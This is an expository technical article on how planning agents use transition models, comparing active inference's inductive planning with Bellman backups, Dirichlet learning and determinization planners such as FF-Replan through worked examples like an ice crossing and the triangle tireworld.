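# Precise priors over state transitions in planning agents: when the assumption is reasonable and what happens when it fails

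## Transition models, goals and three meanings of "precise"

A planning agent predicts the results of its actions and picks the actions whose predicted results suit its goal. Robots, game-playing programs, animals and people can all be planning agents. The agent makes its predictions with a transition model, which gives the probability that each action will lead from each state of the world to each possible next state. It also needs some statement of where it should end up, so that it can choose between actions. Much of the theory of planning assumes that the agent already has both.

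That does no harm in board games. AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level, uses the rules to search ahead, and the rules determine what every move does to the board. AlphaZero and its relatives assume a known model of this kind (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*), whereas the later program MuZero learns its model from play. Outside board games, an agent isn't given the rules. It can only estimate how likely a customer is to buy, or a patient to respond to a drug, and the estimate may be wrong.

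In *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023) describe "inductive planning", a method that works backwards from an intended state. They concede that it has to "assume precise priors over state transitions and intended states", and give two reasons for accepting the assumption. A prior over transitions is what the agent believes about the transition model before it takes in the evidence at hand. Whether the two reasons hold depends first on how planners represent the world, and then a good deal on what "precise" means, which varies between literatures.

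### Markov decision processes

The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition model, and rewards, which are numbers that measure how good it is to take a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Murphy notes that this loses no generality, because the state can always include the relevant history. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state, and the task is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

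*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with an online shop. The state describes the customer, including the contents of the cart and the willingness to keep shopping. The action is the product the shop suggests next. The transition model gives the chances that the customer adds something, keeps browsing or checks out. If the shop knows those chances in advance, finding the most profitable suggestions is a planning problem that standard methods can solve. More realistically, the shop has to learn them while it sells.

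In an MDP, the agent sees which state it is in. Real agents often can't. A robot in a maze, for example, sees only the nearest walls and doors, which may look the same in several places. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, therefore adds observations and the probability of each observation in each state. The agent keeps a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the states it might be in, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every action and observation. In principle, the belief state is all the agent needs to act optimally. Computing the best policy exactly is feasible only for small problems, so planners approximate it for larger ones.

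How good a state is depends on how good the states after it are. The Bellman equation expresses this:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

Here V(s) is the value of state s, the total reward an agent can expect from s onwards if it acts as well as possible. R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the transition probability, and the sum runs over all next states s′. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less; on a short trip it can be 1. When the trip has a fixed last step, the agent can solve the equation by backward induction, starting with the values of the final states and working back one step at a time to the present. For trips with no fixed end, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes value iteration, which repeats the same update until the values settle.

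### The crossing example

Suppose an agent wants to reach a hut on the far side of a sheet of ice. Reaching the hut is worth 1, and each step subtracts 0.1. Crossing the ice takes one step. The ice holds with probability p; otherwise the agent falls into a pit below, which is worth 0, and the trip ends. A detour around the ice takes three steps and never fails.

Backward induction gives the detour a value of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 one step before the hut, 0.8 two steps before it and 0.7 at the start. The ice is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − 0.1 = p − 0.1, so the agent should take it only if p exceeds 0.8. At p = 0.9 the ice is worth 0.1 more than the detour, and at p = 0.7 it is worth 0.1 less.

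The threshold depends on the step cost. If each step costs c, crossing the ice is worth p − c and the detour is worth 1 − 3c, so crossing is better only when p exceeds 1 − 2c. With a step cost of 0.01, the two routes are equally good when the chance of crossing safely is 98 percent.

### Goals as rewards and as distributions

That calculation represented the hut as a reward. This is standard in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. In the simplest form, the agent gets 1 when it reaches the goal state and 0 otherwise. The practice is based on what Murphy's overview calls the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of some numerical signal. Murphy leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, since the answer depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

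A goal can also enter as a probability distribution over the states in which the agent is to end up, an intended-state distribution. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) describes planning in these terms: given beliefs about the initial and the final state, the agent looks for policies that bring the initial distribution as close as possible to the final one. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It averages, over the states the agent predicts, the logarithm of the predicted probability divided by the intended one, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. Say the agent intends to be at the hut with probability 0.99 and in the pit with probability 0.01. The detour, which leads to the hut for certain, has a divergence of 0.01. The ice with p = 0.5 has one of 1.61. (The cost of the steps is missing from this comparison and would have to come in separately.)

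Active inference, a theory associated mainly with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, takes this second route. It treats perception, learning and action as inference in a single probabilistic model, which contains the probabilities of observations given states, the transition model and a belief about the initial state. Goals are prior beliefs about where the agent will be, and they replace the cost functions used elsewhere, as *What is value* explains. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) describes two quantities that such an agent minimises. Variational free energy measures how badly the model fits past observations, and minimising it amounts to approximate Bayesian updating. Expected free energy scores plans. In one form it is the sum of risk, which is the divergence between predicted and preferred states, and ambiguity, which is how uncertain the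 observations would remain even if the agent knew the state. An agent in a dark room may therefore switch on the light first. The agent considers plans with lower expected free energy more probable and acts accordingly. Not everyone in the field considers expected free energy essential, and *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) derives a version of the theory without it.

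### Concentrated, sharp, accurate

Three properties of a belief go by the name "precise", and they come apart.

A distribution is concentrated if it puts nearly all its probability on one outcome. The limiting case is the Dirac distribution, which gives one outcome probability one. The active inference literature normally uses "precise" in this sense. In a maze simulation, for instance, Friston and colleagues gave the agent a preference for white squares over black ones with a log odds ratio of either one (a probability of about 0.73) or four (about 0.98), and called the stronger preference precise. The agent cut across a black square on its way to the target under the weaker preference but kept to white squares under the stronger one.

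A belief is precise, or sharp, if a single probability distribution expresses it. If an agent knows only that p lies between 0.6 and 0.9, and does not judge any value in that range more likely than another, its belief is a set of distributions, called an uncertainty set in robust planning. Philosophers call such a belief imprecise. Precision in this sense does not depend on how extreme the probabilities are, so a probability of 0.5 is as precise as one of 0.99.

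A model is accurate if its probabilities are close to the true ones. Suilen and colleagues mean both accuracy and sharpness when they say that MDPs make a restrictive assumption, that the transition probabilities "need to be precisely known". They point out that in data-driven applications one can only estimate the probabilities from samples, which introduces statistical error.

An agent that knows a coin is fair has a sharp belief, because it consists of one distribution, and an accurate one, because that distribution is the true one. The belief is not at all concentrated, because no forecast over two outcomes could be more spread out. An agent that is 99 percent sure the ice will hold, when the true chance is 30 percent, has a belief that is sharp and concentrated but inaccurate. Because of that belief, the agent goes onto the ice for a true expected value of 0.2, when the detour would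 have given 0.7.

The agent that places p between 0.6 and 0.9 differs from both. If the true value is 0.75, its belief contains the truth but is not sharp. The belief also leaves the choice open, since the ice might be worth anything from 0.5 to 0.8. Containing the truth is a weaker merit than accuracy in a single distribution, because the interval from 0 to 1 always contains the true value but doesn't help an agent choose how to cross.

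Textbook planning needs a transition model that is sharp and accurate. The Bellman equation requires one probability for each transition, and if those probabilities are wrong, the values will be wrong too. The probabilities do not have to be concentrated near zero or one, and the calculation works just as well when p is known to be 0.5. Inductive planning also needs concentration, because it sorts transitions into those it treats as possible and those it does not. Friston and colleagues say that very high precision allows them to replace arithmetic on probabilities with yes-or-no logic. An argument that an agent will learn the true probabilities therefore does not show that they are near zero or one.

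### Chance in the world and ignorance of the chances

A forecast can be spread out for two different reasons. One agent may know that p is 0.5, so the next crossing is a matter of luck and there is nothing left to find out. Another may have no idea what p is and regard every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Its forecast for a single crossing is also 0.5, the average of those values. On a single trip, both agents value the ice at 0.4 and take the detour.

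The two cases differ when the agent crosses the same ice twice. If p is known to be 0.5, the result of the first crossing doesn't change the forecast for the second, so both succeed with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If p is unknown and uniform, the probability is the average of p² over the interval from 0 to 1, which is 1/3. It is higher because a successful first crossing, which has probability 1/2, makes high values of p more credible. That raises the forecast for the second crossing to 2/3, and 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

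This gives the ignorant agent a motive the other one lacks, which is to try the ice in order to learn about it. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many trips lie ahead. Trying the ice once lowers the expected value of that trip by 0.3, from 0.7 to 0.4. If the agent knew p, it would take the ice in the one case in five where p exceeds 0.8 and gain 0.1 on average in those cases, so knowing p is worth 0.02 per trip. Even if a single crossing revealed p completely, the experiment would be worthwhile only for an agent with more than 15 further trips to make. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the tradeoff between exploration and exploitation.

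Not knowing p is also different from partial observability. Murphy explains that in a POMDP as usually defined, the agent knows the parameters but cannot see the states. On the ice, the agent sees the state but does not know p. But the same mathematics covers both cases, because one can treat the unknown parameter as a hidden part of the state that never changes.

Agents usually record such ignorance with Dirichlet counts. For each state and action, the agent keeps one positive number per possible next state. Dividing each number by the total gives the forecast for that next state, and *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) states this formula for the general case. After every observed transition, the agent adds one to the matching count. *pymdp* (2022), which describes a software library for active inference, calls the values "pseudocounts" because the starting values work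 as if the agent had already seen each outcome that many times.

The ice has two possible outcomes, and the uniform belief about p corresponds to counts of 1 and 1. One success changes the counts to 2 and 1 and gives a forecast of 2/3, as before. Three successes in a row bring the forecast to 4/5, the break-even point, so the ice becomes the better route only after a fourth.

The size of the counts matters as well as their ratio. Counts of 1 and 1 give the same forecast as counts of 100 and 100, but a single success moves the forecast to 2/3 with the smaller pair and only to 101/201, or about 0.502, with the larger. Large counts therefore act almost like a known chance, and as both counts grow, the probability of two safe crossings falls from 1/3 towards 1/4. Small starting counts let a single observation change the forecast a lot. Friston and colleagues start the counts that link states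 to observations in their simulations at 1/32. If the counts for the ice started that low, one lucky crossing would raise the forecast to 33/34, or about 0.97.

An agent can also plan with its counts. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the Bayes-adaptive MDP, in which each state combines an ordinary state with the current counts. Because the agent foresees how a crossing would change its counts, the Bellman equation accounts for the benefit of learning without a separate term for curiosity. *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012) notes that the enlarged problem has infinitely many states, although it can be solved exactly over a limited number of steps from a given starting point.

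Counts can also be slow to reflect what the agent has seen. In most problems only a few states can follow a given action, but *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) warns that in a large state space, an agent with a Dirichlet prior may need many examples before its forecasts reflect this. If a thousand possible next states each start with a count of 1, then after a hundred transitions to the same state, the agent gives that state a probability of only 101/1100, or about 9 percent.

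Da Costa and colleagues add that counts only grow, so the agent keeps becoming more confident, which is fine as long as the environment stays roughly constant. An agent that starts from counts of 1 and 1 and crosses safely a thousand times in winter puts the chance of success at 1001/1002. Ten falls in a row during the thaw lower it only to 1001/1012, or about 0.99.

The agent can now be uncertain about both p and the outcome of the next crossing, so concentration can occur at two levels. After ten thousand crossings, half of them failures, the agent's belief about p is tightly concentrated near 0.5. Its forecast for the next crossing is still as spread out as before, and more data will not change that if the true chance is 0.5. Both beliefs are sharp throughout because Dirichlet counts always describe a single distribution over the possible values of p.

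### The question

Friston and colleagues discuss the assumption after presenting three sets of simulations, in which agents play Pong, find their way through a maze and solve the Tower of Hanoi. They write that inductive planning is "only apt when one has precisely stated goals and knowledge about ...", and argue that this assumption is reasonable for active inference on two grounds. Intended states are precise by stipulation, because an agent that intends something must already have specified, more or less exactly, what it is to bring about. Transition models become precise through learning, because minimising expected free energy by learning means maximising the mutual information (how much one variable reveals about another) between hidden states and their observed outcomes, and between each hidden state and the next.

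## Planning backwards from an intended state

An agent that looks only one step ahead has trouble with distant goals. If the goal is twelve moves away, every next move may look equally good. Looking twelve moves ahead would help, but with five possible actions per move there are 244 million sequences. Inductive planning begins at the goal and works out which states can lead to it. The agent then only has to pick a next move that brings it one step closer.

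Friston and colleagues base the method on the observation that an agent may be unsure which state comes next and still be certain which states cannot come next. If the agent also knows its current state and the state it will end up in, it can rule out every action that leads to a state from which it cannot reach that end state.

### The algorithm

The agent first represents its intended state as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per state that has a 1 at the intended state and a 0 everywhere else. This is the most concentrated intended-state distribution possible. The intended state is separate from the agent's ordinary preferences, which concern what the agent observes along the way, and an agent can have both. If the agent has several intended states, it heads for the one it can reach in the fewest steps.

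The agent then converts its transition model into a true-or-false table. The entry for a pair of states is true if some action leads from the first to the second with a probability above a small threshold, ε. An agent that learns its model from Dirichlet counts needs this threshold because its counts all start above zero, which gives every transition some probability. With ε = 0, it would treat every state as one step from the goal.

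With this table, the agent grows a set of states backwards from the goal:

I₀ = the intended state

Iₙ₊₁ = all states with a true entry to at least one state in Iₙ

I₁ contains the states from which the agent can reach the goal in one move, I₂ those from which it can do so in two, and so on. If the agent can also stay where it is, a state in one set is also in every later set. The agent keeps computing sets until one contains its current state. In one example from the maze simulation described below, the agent is in state 20 and intends to reach state 64. State 20 first appears in I₁₂, so the shortest route has twelve moves.

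If the current state first appears in Iₙ, a good move should leave the goal n − 1 moves away, so the next state should be in Iₙ₋₁. The agent assigns a large penalty to all other states. For each plan, it multiplies this penalty by the predicted probability of landing in one of those states and adds the result to the plan's expected free energy. Among the plans that avoid the penalty, it chooses as before, by how much it would learn and how well the outcomes would match its preferences. It repeats the procedure after every move.

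Inductive planning passes back only true or false, not the probability-weighted values that backward induction uses in the crossing example, so it treats all transitions above the threshold the same.

### A corridor of five rooms

Take a corridor of five rooms in which the agent intends to be in room 5. It can step left, step right or stay. A step succeeds with probability 0.95 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. With a threshold of 0.1, each room has true entries to itself and to its neighbours, and the set grows by one room per round:

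| Moves to the goal | Rooms in the set |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| at most 1 | 4, 5 |
| at most 2 | 3, 4, 5 |
| at most 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| at most 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

Room 2 is in the set after three rounds, so the next state of an agent there should be room 3, 4 or 5, and rooms 1 and 2 carry a penalty. Friston and colleagues derive the penalty from the logarithm of a small number. If that number is 0.001, the default in the software library pymdp, the penalty is 6.9. Staying or stepping left incurs the full penalty. Stepping right incurs it only if the step fails, so the expected penalty is 0.05 × 6.9, or about 0.35. In active inference, the probability of a plan falls exponentially with its expected penalty. If the plans are otherwise equal and the agent uses the penalties without rescaling them, stepping right is about 700 times as probable as either alternative.

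That result depends on the agent knowing which room it is in. When it is unsure, it calculates for each round the probability that its current room is in the set, and uses the first round at which this probability reaches its maximum. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.9 to room 2 and 0.1 to room 1. The maximum now comes after four rounds, when the set first includes room 1. The agent therefore plans as if it were four moves away, and room 2 is an acceptable next state. The expected cost of staying drops to 0.69 and that of stepping right to 0.03, so stepping right is only about twice as probable as staying.

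Inductive planning needs precise beliefs about the present state as well as about transitions and goals. Friston and colleagues accept this, saying that intentional behaviour in their sense requires precise beliefs about hidden states, and that a baby, which has no precise model of such states, could not by definition act intentionally.

### Pong

The first of the three simulations imitates a laboratory experiment in which cultured neurons moved the paddle in a simplified version of the video game Pong. A ball bounces diagonally around a box 5 units wide and 6 high, and both ball and paddle move at most one unit per time step. The agent observes 30 pixels, each on or off. Whenever the paddle misses the ball, the agent receives random input on all 30 pixels.

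Friston and colleagues supplied the transition model. It has 40 hidden states in a fixed cycle and a separate component for the paddle, which can move left, move right or stay. The agent had to learn the observation model, which specifies which pixels go with which states. It also had to learn that it controlled the paddle.

The supplied cycle fits the game closely. If the ball reverses as soon as it reaches a wall, it takes 8 steps to cross the box and return and 10 to go up and down, so it repeats its course every 40 steps. Friston and colleagues attribute the precision of the learned observation model to the precise transition model. Their agent could learn what each state looks like because it already knew the order of the states, which leaves open whether it could have learned that order too.

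In a run of 512 time steps, or about two minutes of play, the agent without intended states missed the ball for about the first 150 steps. After that it produced rallies of one to seven hits, although it received no reward for hitting the ball. It had learned that certain states lead to unpredictable pixels, and expected free energy penalizes plans for this ambiguity. But the agent could avoid those states only when they were imminent. In a box 8 units wide and 4 high, where the paddle has to start moving earlier, learning took about twice as long and no rally exceeded four hits.

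Friston and colleagues then marked the states in which the paddle hits the ball as intended states and repeated the harder game. The agent now managed rallies of four to six hits after about a minute of simulated time and played fluently after three minutes.

### The maze

In the second simulation, the agent moved through a maze of 100 squares and saw only whether its current square was white (allowed) or black (not allowed). Friston and colleagues gave it the list of squares and the effects of its five actions (one step in each of four directions, or staying put). The agent learned the colours by exploring for 256 time steps, and it did not return to any square until it had seen them all. It received a target square as its intended state only after this exploration.

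The true/false table explains why the agent crossed a black square only under the weaker of its two preferences for white. Before the induction starts, the program removes from the table any transitions into states the agent is sufficiently averse to. With the stronger preference, this removed transitions into black squares and left a route of about 20 steps. With the weaker one, those transitions stayed in the table, so the induction treated the maze's black walls as passable. The weaker preference still entered expected free energy, but it kept the agent on white squares only until the agent reached a barrier.

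### The Tower of Hanoi

*Problem Solving as Probabilistic Inference with Subgoaling* (Donnarumma, Maisto and Pezzulo, 2016) describes the standard Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves three discs of different sizes between three rods, one disc at a time, and may never put a disc on a smaller one. That puzzle has 27 positions. Friston and colleagues use four coloured balls on three towers and let any ball lie on any other, which gives 360 arrangements.

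Here the agent had learned both its transition model and its observation model. Friston and colleagues explain that an agent can learn both from scratch if someone shows it each arrangement of the balls and then each rearrangement.

Two agents attempted the same 100 problems, with 12 moves for each problem, and both evaluated only their next move. One preferred observations that matched the target arrangement but had no intended state. It could make some progress because an arrangement with a few balls in the right place partly matches the target. This was enough for problems that need up to four moves, but the agent failed on all those that need five or more. The other agent had the target as its intended state and solved all 100 problems, including those that need eight or more moves.

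The comparison shows how much induction adds to an agent that looks one move ahead. A more demanding comparison would use an agent that looks several moves ahead or one that uses ordinary backward induction, which also solves puzzles of this size.

All three tasks have transitions that are certain or nearly certain. The ball in Pong follows a fixed course, a step in the maze leads to the neighbouring square, and moving a ball between towers has only one result. The random input after a miss in Pong affects what the agent observes, not how the ball moves. The simulations therefore don't test how well the method works when actions often have unintended results.

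### What the assumption saves

The transition model for the Tower of Hanoi has 360 × 360 × 5 entries. With each entry reduced to true or false, the agent can plan 64 moves ahead within milliseconds. Friston and colleagues ran the 100 problems in less than ten seconds.

Most of this speed comes from working backwards. With five options per move, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁴ sequences of 64 moves, far too many for any computer to compare. The induction instead makes 64 passes through a table of 360 × 360 entries, which takes about 8 million true-or-false checks. The Bellman equation also works backwards. It needs about 41 million multiplications over the same 64 moves because it evaluates each of the five options separately, and an ordinary laptop can do these in under a second. Replacing arithmetic with logic takes several times less computation, but the Bellman equation was already feasible for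 an agent that can see its state.

Inductive planning saves even more computation when the agent cannot see its state. An exact planner must then find values for infinitely many belief states and predict how each possible observation would change its beliefs. Inductive planning works backwards through the 360 states themselves and uses the agent's beliefs only to estimate which one the agent is in. This shortcut works if the agent is nearly certain of its state, as it is when all the balls are in view.

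### Later versions

*Neural Computation* published the work two years later as *Active Inference and Intentional Behavior* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2025), which calls the method "inductive inference" instead of inductive planning. The published abstract reports the same three simulations and describes the abilities of cultured neurons a little more cautiously.

In a later paper, *From pixels to planning*, Friston, Heins and colleagues (2024) also state the condition on transitions, describing the method as an efficient form of active inference "under precise beliefs about transitions". They apply it to models that an agent builds from video frames, in which a single top-level state, called an event, represents a short stretch of play. For a larger game of Pong, they recorded 21,280 frames of random play and kept 1,024 of them, all from stretches that led from one hit to the next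 without a miss. The program condensed these into 233 events, each lasting four time steps. Working backwards from the events that contain a hit showed that nearly every event leads to a hit within 16 events.

This agent learned its transitions from examples, but the form of the model guaranteed that they would be precise. In the training frames, one event could have up to three different successors. Zaghw, Pashea and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the method and translated its code into Python. In *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference*, they explain that the program puts such successors into separate transition tables, so an event has only one successor within each table. Friston and colleagues then give the agent the prior belief that it controls the transitions between events.

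In Pong that belief is roughly right, because the branches come from different movements of the paddle. It is less accurate in the simplified version of Breakout that Friston and colleagues also tested, where the player hits rows of targets with a ball. After a miss or a reset, the ball reappears at a random position. The model stores the resulting branches in the same way, although the agent cannot control where the ball appears.

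These simulations also included some randomness in the actions, so the paddle occasionally moved differently than the agent predicted. The Pong agent never missed the ball in the reported run. The Breakout agent missed occasionally and recovered once it recognised an event from its training. Friston and colleagues did not compare either agent with other methods, and they concede that models of this kind are "necessarily brittle" because they cannot respond to events they have not encountered before.

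The Python package pymdp now implements the method, and the user sets the threshold and the number of backward steps. One pymdp example places an agent in the middle of a 7 by 7 grid, with one corner as its intended state, a threshold of 0.1 and seven backward steps. The agent arrives after six moves. The trip takes twelve moves from the opposite corner, so the example raises the number of backward steps to 14, since the induction would otherwise end before it reached the agent. In both cases the agent's transition model is a copy of the one that runs the grid.

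A second pymdp tutorial sets the threshold at 0.5 and omits expected information gain because a "deterministic model is assumed". At that threshold, at most one result of each action can count as possible, so the table is deterministic even if the probabilities are not. Conor Heins, who announced version 1.0.0 of the library, recommends the method particularly for long-range planning in "deterministic or near-deterministic settings".

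Planners can also keep an intended state without reducing everything to true or false. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) defines the inductive cost as the average negative logarithm of a prior over future states, so a state's cost reflects its distance from the goal. In the corridor, room 1 would then have a higher cost than room 2, whereas the original rule treats both alike when the agent is in room 2. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) also places a prior on the desired final state, but combines it with the full transition model by passing probabilities back and forth between time steps, so it can still distinguish a route that usually works from one that rarely does.

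## When possible transitions are treated as certain

Inductive planning treats all transitions above its threshold the same, so with a threshold of 0.1, a transition with probability 0.15 counts as much as one with probability 0.99. This did no harm in Friston and colleagues' simulations, where nearly every transition was certain. The crossing example shows what happens when a shortcut often fails.

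### The ice at p = 0.6

Suppose the ice holds with probability 0.6. The agent works backwards from the hut and finds two states that are one move away, the last stop on the detour and the start. The start counts as one move away because the ice sometimes holds, so the only next state the agent accepts from there is the hut.

The first step of the detour is certain to lead somewhere else, so it incurs the full penalty of 6.9. Stepping onto the ice incurs the penalty only if the agent falls, so its expected penalty is 0.4 × 6.9, or 2.8. The ice is worth 0.5 and the detour is worth 0.7, but if the plans are otherwise equal, the agent is about 63 times as likely to choose the ice.

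The result is the same for any p above the threshold, because the expected penalty is always lower for the ice, by p × 6.9. At p = 0.15 the ice is worth only 0.05, yet the agent still prefers it by nearly three to one. Once p falls below the threshold, the start counts as three moves from the hut, and the first step of the detour becomes acceptable.

A threshold of 0.8 would give the right answer here, but only because it happens to equal the break-even point, which changes with the step cost.

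Probabilities still matter for the next move, since the agent weights the penalty by its forecast. Given a choice between two sheets of ice, each one step wide, it prefers the firmer one. But if each sheet lies behind a safe first step, the agent rates the two first steps equally, even if one leads to ice that holds with probability 0.9 and the other to ice that holds with probability 0.15.

### What could reverse the choice

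The penalty is only one part of a plan's score, so a strong enough aversion to the pit can still make the agent choose the detour. Suppose the agent can see where it is, and its ordinary preferences rank the hut and the stops on the detour equally but the pit lower. The ice leads to the pit with probability 0.4, so 0.4 times the aversion has to make up for both the difference of 4.1 in the penalties and the credit of 0.7 that the ice gets in expected free energy because an uncertain result is informative. This requires a log odds ratio of 12, so the agent must consider the pit about 170,000 times less probable a priori than a stop on the detour.

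In the maze, a ratio of four was enough because the program removed the transitions into black squares from the table. The same step would not help on the ice. The program would delete the transition from the start to the pit but keep the one from the start to the hut, because the table does not record that the same action can lead to both. Removing transitions would help only if the route passed through a disliked state, such as a separate state for standing on the ice.

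### FF-Replan

Determinization replaces uncertain transitions with certain ones before planning. It appeals to researchers because classical planners, which assume that every action has exactly one result, are very fast. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a program that makes a deterministic copy of a probabilistic problem and passes it to FF, a classical planner. The program follows the resulting plan until it reaches an unexpected state, then plans again from there.

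Two methods turn a probabilistic planning problem into a deterministic one. Single-outcome determinization keeps only the most likely result of each action. All-outcomes determinization turns every possible result into a separate action, so the planner can pick the result it wants. If an agent had to cross ice and might fall, this planner would pick "cross safely" and never consider "fall".

Inductive planning with a low threshold resembles the all-outcomes version, since a route can use any transition whose probability is above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it is closer to the single-outcome version, except that the table omits any action with no outcome above 0.5.

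FF-Replan did surprisingly well. The single-outcome version won the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2004, where most entrants used methods based on MDPs. Yoon and colleagues later ran the all-outcomes version on the same problems. In 14 problems that involved stacking blocks or delivering boxes, actions could fail but never did lasting damage. The all-outcomes version succeeded in every attempt at all 14, and the single-outcome version in every attempt at 12. Results on the other problems varied much more:

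| Problem (2004) | Single-outcome | All-outcomes | Best other planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip whose steps rarely succeed and need repeating | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Flat tyres, spares on only one of two routes | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| Flat tyres, but the driver can pay for help | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Tower of Hanoi with risky double moves | 0 | 11 | 17 |
| Blocks that may explode | 3 | 5 | 0 |

The numbers are successful attempts out of 30. In the first problem, the single-outcome version dropped the rare successes and so found no plan. An inductive planner with too high a threshold would fail for the same reason. The two tyre problems are similar, except that in one the driver can call for help and so never gets permanently stuck.

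FF-Replan did not officially enter the 2006 competition, but Yoon and colleagues tested its all-outcomes version on that year's problems. It beat the winner in eight of nine domains. Averaged over the nine, it succeeded in 77 percent of attempts, compared with 54 percent for the winner. But it was sometimes wasteful. In one blocks domain it needed 73 actions per success, while a planner that solved every problem there needed 37.

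Yoon and colleagues credit these results to the speed of deterministic planners and to competition problems that rarely required much planning for chance events. In the 2006 tyre domain, for example, the program succeeded in 82 percent of attempts, but many problems did not require a careful choice of route, and on some of the others, by chance, it did not get a flat tyre.

FF-Replan can also produce plans that rely on accidents. *Planning with Noisy Probabilistic Relational Rules* (2014) gives the example of a robot that puts a ball on a cube, from which the ball occasionally falls onto the table. If the goal is to get the ball onto the table, FF-Replan may plan to put it on the cube, treating the fall as certain.

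One of the two remedies Yoon and colleagues suggest is hindsight optimization, which draws random futures, plans for each as if the agent knew it in advance, and chooses the action that most often comes first in those plans. This would still fail on the ice at p = 0.6. The ice holds in 60 percent of the futures, and crossing it is the better route in all of those, so the method chooses to cross.

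Policy rollout instead simulates each possible first action many times, uses FF-Replan to finish each trip, and averages the results. It would detect the problem because four in ten simulated crossings would end in the pit. A prototype did significantly better than plain FF-Replan on the 2006 exploding-blocks problems.

### Avoidable dead ends

Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, worked out when replanning is worse than planning with probabilities. They call such problems "probabilistically interesting". *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) summarizes their conditions. There must be several routes to the goal, and the agent's choice of action must affect which one it ends up on. There must also be a dead end, a state from which the agent can no longer reach the goal, and two actions that may both lead to the goal but carry different risks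 of reaching the dead end.

Their simplest example closely resembles the crossing. A person is stuck on a roof because the ladder has fallen. Someone will put it back if the person calls for help, but climbing down alone carries a 40 percent risk of a fatal fall. Climbing looks safe if the planner considers only the most likely outcome, or if it can choose the outcome. Replanning cannot correct the mistake, because the planner detects it only after the fall.

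A third determinization does solve this example. It also lets the planner choose outcomes, but gives each outcome a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of its probability. Climbing down safely then has a penalty of 0.51, and calling for help has a penalty of 0.

This version can fail when an action has several good outcomes. Suppose a ferry lands on the north or the south shore, each with probability 0.5, and the agent can easily walk to the hut from either. The ferry always gets the agent to the hut, but the planner counts only one landing and gives it a penalty of 0.69. It therefore chooses to cross ice that holds with probability 0.6, because the penalty is only 0.51.

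### The triangle tireworld

The triangle tireworld extends the same trap over many moves. A driver crosses a triangular network of one-way roads, and every move may cause a flat tyre. Only some locations have spares, and a driver with a flat and no spare is stuck for good. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) traces the problem to Little and Thiebaux.

In a small example triangle, the direct route has two moves, with no spare at the stop between them. The long route has four moves, with a spare at each of its three stops. If each move causes a flat with probability 0.4, the driver can fit a spare wherever there is one, and a flat on arrival at the goal does no harm, then the direct route succeeds with probability 0.6 and the long route always succeeds. Tolpin sets the reward at 10 for arriving and −10 for getting stuck, so the expected reward is 2 for the direct route and 10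 for the long one, ignoring a small penalty per step.

Larger triangles make the direct route worse:

| Moves on the direct route | Stops without a spare | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 60% |
| 4 | 3 | 22% |
| 6 | 5 | 8% |

Both versions of FF-Replan always take the direct route, since "no flat" is the most likely outcome and the most convenient one. Inductive planning does too, because the first stop on the long route is not on a shortest path. The first-move penalties are the same as on the ice, so the agent prefers the direct route by about 63 to one if the plans are otherwise equal.

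A planner that accounts for chance can still fail often in this domain. Tolpin tested two methods that learn from randomly simulated trips and keep some randomness in their choices. At their better settings, they reached the goal in 57 and 58 percent of trips on the easiest problem reported, and in 30 and 28 percent on the hardest.

### Weak, strong and strong cyclic plans

Alessandro Cimatti and colleagues distinguish three guarantees that a plan can give when actions have several possible results and the planner has no probabilities for them. A weak plan reaches the goal if its actions have favorable results. A strong plan reaches it within a limited number of steps, whichever results occur. A strong cyclic plan may have to repeat steps, but the goal always remains reachable. If every possible result has a fixed probability above zero, an agent that follows a strong cyclic plan eventually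 reaches the goal with probability one.

| | Weak | Strong cyclic | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the ice | yes | no | no |
| Taking the detour | yes | yes | yes |
| Stepping right in the corridor | yes | yes | no |

The corridor plan is not strong because a step fails with probability 0.05 and could, in principle, keep failing.

Inductive planning guarantees only a weak plan, one that may reach the intended state but could fail, because it adds a state to the set if any possible transition from that state leads into the set. Friston and colleagues say that the method in principle guarantees that the agent selects policies that lead to the intended state, if it can be reached. This is true only when every action has a single result. The all-outcomes version of FF-Replan also guarantees only a weak plan, because it chooses an action only if some sequence starting with that action has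 a nonzero chance of success.

The induction identifies the pit as a dead end, because the pit never enters any of the sets, but it does not exclude actions that might lead there.

A stricter rule would exclude them. It adds a state only if some action there has all its possible results in the set, which is called computing the strong preimage. In the crossing example, this adds the last stop on the detour, then the first stop, then the start, so the agent takes the detour. But the agent also takes the detour at p = 0.99, when the ice is worth 0.89. The stricter rule ignores probabilities, as the original does, but its mistakes come from being too cautious.

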